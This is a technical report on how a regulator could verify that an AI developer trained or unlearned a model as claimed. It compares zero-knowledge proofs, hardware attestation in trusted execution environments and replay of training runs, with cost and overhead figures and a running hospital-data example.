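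The largest models with published proofs of training steps have 13 billion weights. Liao and colleagues prove the forward pass, the gradients and the update of LoRA's added weights, but not the training of the base model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one GPU, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments. They estimate that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Wang co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent check. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 such steps would take up to three days to prove on one GPU.

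*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports shorter times, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues could not find the model size these times apply to.

Part of the delay comes from the arithmetic. AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The developer also has to commit to every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with seven billion weights, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processed one layer at a time.

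If the thousandfold overhead also applied to the trillion-parameter example, proving the original training would cost about $700 billion. Proving the 1,000-step unlearning run would cost about $8 million and occupy 1,000 chips for almost six months. These figures may be too low, since both runs update all the weights. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, training only added weights reduces the number of constraints about tenfold.

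Developers can also prove that training had a particular property, such as differential privacy, which matters because a differentially private model may already satisfy certified removal. The proof has to show that the developer limited the size of each example's gradient and added the right noise. One such system took 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 weights, and the verifier had to stay online throughout. Xia and colleagues list a newer system that takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example for models with up to 11.2 million weights.

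### A permanent list of removed records

A proof of one unlearning run would leave the regulator with two problems. The developer might have trained the original model dishonestly, and it could add the letters again the following week. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore require proofs for the model's whole history, starting from initial weights and an empty dataset. Let D be the set of training records and U the set of removed ones. The developer publishes hashes of both, along with a hash of the model, and provides three kinds of proof:

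- **Proof of training:** the new model is the result of applying the agreed training function to the previous state and the added records. U has not changed, and no record is in both D and U.
- **Proof of unlearning:** the new model is the result of applying the agreed unlearning function to the previous state and the records to be removed. U still contains all its earlier entries as well as the new ones, and no record is in both D and U.
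- **Proof of non-membership:** a particular letter is in U. Since D and U have no record in common, the letter is not in D.

If the developer later tried to train on a removed letter, the letter would be in both sets and the proof of training would fail. The protocol relies on an honest majority of users or an auditor to check every update, so a patient can stop checking once the letter is in U.

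Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol on the small linear regression, removing 10 of its 100 examples. They compared full retraining, amnesiac unlearning (subtracting the logged updates) and gradient ascent on the removed examples.

| | Retraining | Amnesiac unlearning | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in the unlearning proof | 8.1 million | 0.6 million | 0.9 million |
| Time to prove unlearning | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
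| Time to verify it | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |

Proving the original training took about four and a half minutes with each method, and proving non-membership took less than a second. The largest model was a neural network with four hidden units, whose training took 24 minutes to prove and almost 7 minutes to verify. An ordinary laptop could replay any of these runs in far less time than checking the proof takes, so at this size the main benefit is secrecy. A different version of the proof system verified the linear regression's training in under a second, but proving it took 34 minutes and each user needed about 8 minutes of preparation.

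### Masks and forged minibatches

*zkUnlearner* proves exact unlearning of individual values within a record, as well as of whole records or classes. The developer commits to the dataset and to a mask, a table of bits that controls which parts of the data training may use. For example, if a patient's record contains an age, a postcode and a diagnosis, setting the bit for the diagnosis to zero replaces that value with zero in every gradient calculation, while the age and postcode stay in use. The proof shows that the committed new model came from retraining on the committed data with the mask applied.

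The dataset and the circuit stay the same after each request, and the hidden mask does not reveal how many records the developer removed. Reusing the circuit is particularly helpful with Groth16, the proof system used in the tests, because Groth16 needs a trusted setup for each circuit. In this setup, someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. In return, as Eisenhofer and colleagues note, Groth16 proofs have a constant size and take constant time to check.

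*zkUnlearner* also tries to stop the developer from picking minibatches that imitate the removed data. It selects minibatches with a verifiable random function, which computes random-looking numbers from a secret key and proves that the developer did not choose them. Random selection does not help if the retain set contains a duplicate of a removed letter, so the developer must also prove how closely each example's update resembles the removed example's update. Examples that come too close are marked as suspicious. In the hospital case, this could wrongly flag many appointment letters, and the regulator would still have to decide what to do about them.

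### Unlearning on someone else's device

ZK-APEX, by Maheri and colleagues, addresses a different situation, in which a company distributes a model to phones and each phone adapts it to its owner's private data. The company later wants every phone to unlearn certain examples and to prove it has done so without revealing its adapted model. The phone therefore has the developer's role, and the company is the verifier.

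The company sends a public mask that marks the weights most closely linked to the forget set. The phone sets these weights to zero and adjusts the others to preserve what the model learned from the owner's data. Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 5, and changing them by a and b raises the loss on the owner's data by a² + a · b + b². Setting the first weight to zero (a = −3) raises the loss by 9 if the second weight stays at 5. Increasing the second weight by 1.5 limits the rise to 6.75, the lowest possible, so the new weights are 0 and 6.5.

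The proof shows that the phone zeroed the marked weights and calculated the adjustment by the agreed formula from its committed model and a committed estimate of the loss's curvature. The adjustment is a single calculation that uses no minibatches, so the phone's owner cannot cheat by forging them. For an image classifier, the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory to generate, and was about 400 megabytes. The classifier recovered about 99% of its accuracy on the owner's data. In a separate test of the unlearning method on a language model with 125 million weights, the model recovered only about 70% of its original accuracy.

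### What a proof saves the verifier

With a succinct proof, the developer does almost all the computation. The verifier doesn't need a cluster like the developer's or a facility that both sides trust to hold secret data. It also doesn't need a second party to repeat the training honestly, which Verde requires. Many regulators or hospitals can check the same proof.

The verifier needs no tolerance either, because whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every chip and in any order. A recorded step either satisfies the constraints or does not. But the proof applies only to the fixed-point computation, so it is little evidence about a model trained in BF16. In the example, ordinary arithmetic would give a new weight of 1.33575 instead of 1.34, and over thousands of steps the two runs could end at quite different models. The developer therefore has to deliver the fixed-point weights.

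### What the proof takes as given

A proof of training links the committed model to the committed data, but it cannot show where the data came from. In the protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues, each record combines a user's identifier with the data, so a copy of a letter stored under another identifier, or with one character changed, would have a different hash and could stay in D.

The verifier could ask for further proofs about the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how ZkAudit first proves that the committed weights came from the committed dataset and later lets auditors request the result of a function they choose. A regulator might ask whether any document in the retain set shares a long sequence with one of the letters. This would catch near-copies but not rewordings, and the search would need its own proof.

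The deployed model needs separate evidence too. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest proofs of inference, which show that a committed model produced a given answer. Xia and colleagues list a system that takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. They also list a company's non-peer-reviewed claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model. To save computation, the regulator could request proofs for a random sample of past answers, provided the developer committed to each answer when giving it.

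The parties must also agree on the unlearning procedure. Eisenhofer and colleagues compare this to two computers agreeing on a secure cipher before they communicate, since the rest of the protocol cannot make up for a bad choice. If the parties agree on gradient ascent, the letter moves from D to U exactly as it would after retraining, and the proof of non-membership is just as valid, even though such methods often leave knowledge in the weights. A run with a learning rate of 10⁻¹² would also pass, even though at a scale of 100 that rate rounds to zero and the weights do not change.

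Some proofs concern the finished model instead of the procedure. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT proves a model's loss on test texts rather than its training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts. For 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights, Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to verify. They got these figures by adding up times for individual operations, some measured on artificial inputs and some estimated, rather than by timing a complete proof. The regulator could use this method to compare the losses on the patient letters and on similar unseen letters without access to the weights. The developer couldn't tune the model to the chosen letters after seeing them, but a model that passed might still recover the diagnoses after a little fine-tuning.

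## Can logs signed by secure hardware replace re-execution?

Some processors can sign a statement about the program they ran, including hashes of its inputs and outputs. A regulator can use this statement, called an attestation, to check a run without repeating it, and producing one takes the developer far less computation than producing a cryptographic proof. In 2026 measurements, 16-bit training on protected GPUs took 10% to 13% longer than ordinary training. However, the regulator has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machines, which is difficult when the developer under investigation owns them.

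### How a chip signs a statement

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read or change through software. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the rest of the machine never receives. Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single small program in an enclave. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which works like a separate computer with its own operating system.

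Isolation alone would not help a regulator, because the developer could run a dishonest program in the protected area. So when a protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its image, the file that contains the operating system and programs. The hardware later signs this hash, called the measurement, with a key that never leaves the chip. The chip maker certifies the key, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

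NVIDIA has offered a similar protected mode since its H100 GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other, and the GPU supplies its own signed report on its firmware and settings. Without that report, the developer could attach an ordinary GPU and tamper with its calculations.

### An attested unlearning run

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe a system that attests the training, fine-tuning and testing of language models. In the hospital case, an approximate unlearning run could follow their procedure:

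1. The regulator and the developer agree on an image that contains the training program. The regulator reviews the source code, compiles it and records the measurement that an honest copy should have.
2. The developer starts the image on a protected machine. The processor measures the image, and the GPU produces its report.
3. The regulator sends a new random number, so that the developer cannot answer with an old report.
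4. The program loads the starting weights, the settings and the data into protected memory and hashes them there. If it hashed them on the disk, which the developer controls, the developer could replace a file before the program used it.
5. The program carries out the unlearning and hashes the final weights.
6. The processor combines the random number, the measurement and the hashes in one report, and the hardware signs it.

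| Entry in the signed report | What the regulator compares it with |
|---|---|
| Measurement of the image | The measurement from its own build |
| GPU's report | Reference values from NVIDIA |
| Random number | The number it sent |
| Hash of the starting weights | The hash of the model in use when it issued the order |
| Hash of the forget set | A hash of the hospital's letters in the same format |
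| Hash of the retain set | An earlier report on how the developer prepared the data |
| Hash of the settings | The settings both sides agreed on |
| Hash of the final weights | The model that the developer now serves |

The regulator sees neither the weights nor the other patients' records. But a hash of the retain set does not show that the letters are missing from it. To show this, the developer could run the filter that removes the letters as a separate attested program. The reports on the filter and the unlearning run would then both contain the hash of the filtered data. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe such chains of reports, which can continue through quantization to the model's answers.

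Large datasets need a different kind of hash. They do not fit in protected memory, so the program reads examples from the disk in random order, and an ordinary hash would change with the order. For a dataset of n examples that the program reads once, Chantasantitam and colleagues instead calculate

Hash of the dataset = h(d₁, 1) · h(d₂, 2) · … · h(dₙ, n) modulo q

where h hashes an example together with its position in the dataset, and q is a large prime. The order of the multiplication makes no difference. With q = 11 and the values 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 and the result is 6 in any order. If the developer altered an example so that the 7 became an 8, the result would be 10. Including the position stops the developer from handing over example 9 when the program asked for example 4. Otherwise, it could control the order in which the model saw the data without changing the hash.

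### What researchers have attested so far

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested their system on one H100. The table shows how much time the hashing and signing added.

| Task | Model | Dataset in memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 0.1% | 2.1% |
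| LoRA fine-tuning | Phi-4-Mini, 3.8 billion weights | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Preparing a dataset | none | 0.4% | 37.6% |

Producing the signed reports took about a second. Hashing a dataset on disk took about 2.4 milliseconds per example whatever the task, so it added the largest percentage to the running time of quick tasks such as preparing data. These percentages leave out the slowdown from the protected mode, because the comparison runs used the same protected machine.

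An earlier prototype, *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022), attested exact unlearning by running SISA retraining inside an SGX enclave. The enclave signs a compact list of the records in use, together with hashes that identify the training program and the resulting model. After a deletion, the data's owner can check whether a record is still in the list. The check wrongly reports an absent record as present about 0.3% of the time, so if 300 patient letters were removed, about one would still seem to be there.

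The enclave also signs each prediction together with the hash of the model that made it, so the developer cannot show the regulator a retrained model while still serving the old one. However, the tests covered only a two-layer network and one shard of 56,073 shopping records. The enclave had no GPU, and SGX typically gave programs about 94 megabytes of protected memory.

Attestation can also cover tests of a finished model. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the auditor sends its questions and the developer sends its weights to a protected machine, both encrypted, and neither side sees the other's material. The machine publishes the score and hashes of the model and the test. A regulator could use this to test the hospital model without revealing its questions about the patients to the developer.

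Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. (The paper's summary gives a factor of 21.7, which matches the price on an unprotected processor.) They expect protected GPUs could reduce the factor to about five.

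### The slowdown on several GPUs

Large models train on many GPUs, which constantly exchange gradients over connections that someone could tap, so in the protected mode the GPUs have to encrypt this traffic. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the overhead of this encryption in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary drivers, so they wrote the encryption software themselves.

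In the usual arrangement, n GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it in 2(n − 1) rounds. In each round, every GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives. If one training step requires k such exchanges, each GPU performs

4 · k · (n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. For the largest version of GPT-2 on four GPUs, k was 142, which gives 1,704 operations per step. Training took 41.6 times as long as without protection. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced this to about three times. The average slowdown for six models on four GPUs, before any such tuning, was 8.7 times.

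In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) later measured a much smaller slowdown on hardware with built-in support. They trained two models on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protected mode on and off.

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, BF16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
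| 41 billion weights, FP8 (an 8-bit format) | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The calculations on each GPU took almost no extra time, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication. The difference from the 2025 results probably comes mainly from the built-in encryption, although the two groups also divided the work between GPUs in different ways. Well-configured inference slowed by only 1% to 3%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured an overhead below 10% for inference on a single H100, but warns that training moves much more data between the processor and the GPU.

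Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and tested only one server, so measurements by other groups would be useful. They did not measure how long attestation takes, or training across several servers, where the slowdown could be larger because the protected mode blocks the direct path between a server's network card and its GPUs. Data must instead pass through the processors at both ends, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. A new standard, TDISP, could restore the direct path, but it needs hardware and drivers that were not yet available for their system.

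The trillion-parameter example would need many servers. If the slowdown still stayed between 10% and 13%, the overhead would compare with that of the other methods as follows.

| | Attestation | Replay | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | $70 million to $90 million, every segment | $20 million, 29 of 1,000 segments | about $700 billion, every segment |
| Unlearning run | about $1,000 | about $8,000, the whole run | about $8 million |

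For the original training, attestation would therefore add more overhead than a random spot check, but it would cover every segment. Its overhead would also exceed the 1% that Shavit expects developers to accept readily.

### What the regulator has to trust

Eisenhofer and colleagues note that their cryptographic proofs of unlearning rely only on cryptographic assumptions, whereas an attested proof also depends on the hardware working correctly. In practice, a regulator who accepts an attested proof has to trust several parties as well as the hardware.

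Relying on signed logs means trusting the chip maker and its servers. Intel and NVIDIA certify the signing keys and provide the reference values for genuine firmware, and Chantasantitam and colleagues use an online NVIDIA service to check the GPU's report. A chip maker could certify a key that belongs to no real chip, either by mistake or under government pressure. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the secret data. For training, a second run would also remove the main advantage over replay, which is not having to repeat the computation.

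A measurement identifies the program but doesn't rule out errors or deliberate cheating in its code. Weng and colleagues assume that all code running in the enclave is free of bugs. They also exclude attacks that take control of a program after it starts, because the measurement describes only the program that was loaded. A protected virtual machine contains an entire operating system as well as the training software, so the regulator has a lot of code to review and rebuild.

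*Laminator* (2024), a system for attesting facts about training, relies on outside certifiers as well as the chip maker. The hardware can confirm which file the program read but not where the file came from. Neither the hardware nor a replay would detect a reworded copy of the letters in the retain set.

Cloud customers use TEEs to protect their data from the company operating the machines. In the hospital case, the developer the regulator is checking may own the machines. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protection of Intel and AMD processor enclaves. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their security analysis, while Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption to keep physical attackers out.

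A developer that obtained a signing key could produce a validly signed report for a run that never took place. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. A verifier can reject reports from firmware with known weaknesses, because the hardware also signs the firmware version. But it cannot recognize a forged report if nobody knows that the key has leaked.

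The regulator could require the run to take place where the developer has no physical access, such as a cloud provider's data center or a site with independent guards. The regulator would then have to trust the operator not to collude with the developer. That may be acceptable in a dispute over one hospital's letters, but governments that suspect each other of cheating on a treaty would probably want stronger evidence.

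### Compared with replay

Attestation has to be in place before a run begins. If the developer trained the original model on ordinary machines, no later report can show what data was used. The developer could attest the unlearning run, but the report would only contain a hash of the starting weights, and a replay of that run would also take those weights as given. A verifier with a complete transcript can still replay a run from years ago if suitable hardware and software remain available.

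Unlike replay, attestation lets a verifier check a new run without a cluster, access to the training data or a tolerance for numerical differences. Cryptographic proofs have the same advantages.

The measured program can also choose the minibatches inside protected memory, so the developer cannot replace their entries afterwards. The regulator should supply the random seed, for example by deriving the seed from the number it sends in step 3. If the developer chose the seed, it could repeat the run until it got a model it preferred and submit only that run's report.

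### Checking a signed log by replay

A regulator that does not fully trust the hardware can replay part of an attested run. The training program would sign the hash of every checkpoint during training, and the regulator would later repeat randomly chosen segments on its own machines. If the developer had used a leaked key to sign a log with many invented segments, the sample would probably include one. A mismatch would then indicate a fault or forgery that the regulator could not detect from the signatures alone.

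The log must contain enough information for a replay. The dataset hash described earlier ignores the order of the examples, so the program must also record the seed or the minibatches. The verifier should preferably use the protected mode too. According to Asad and Grunseid, this mode blocks a feature that some programs use to combine numbers from several GPUs, so these programs have to use another method. A replay without the protected mode might therefore add numbers in a different order and fail to match an honest log.

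TrustFL, which Weng and colleagues describe, combines the two methods in the opposite way. It was built for federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model on their own data. Each participant trains on an ordinary GPU and saves the intermediate models in a Merkle tree, whose root stays in an enclave on the same machine. After training, the enclave re-executes a few randomly chosen stretches of training and compares the results. Training needs no protected GPU, but the enclave has the same limitation as any verifier that checks a random sample.

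The replay could also run in a protected virtual machine at a neutral site. The developer would check the measurement of the replay program before sending encrypted data, and the program would report only whether the results matched. This resembles Shavit's trusted cluster, but the developer would rely on the chip maker as well as the people guarding the site.

How much replay helps depends on the kind of cheating. Replaying randomly chosen segments of the original training run would probably miss a single forged one, so the regulator would still rely almost entirely on the hardware to catch it. The unlearning run is short enough for the regulator to replay in full, so the signed log would be useful there mainly if the developer refused to let anyone else handle its weights.
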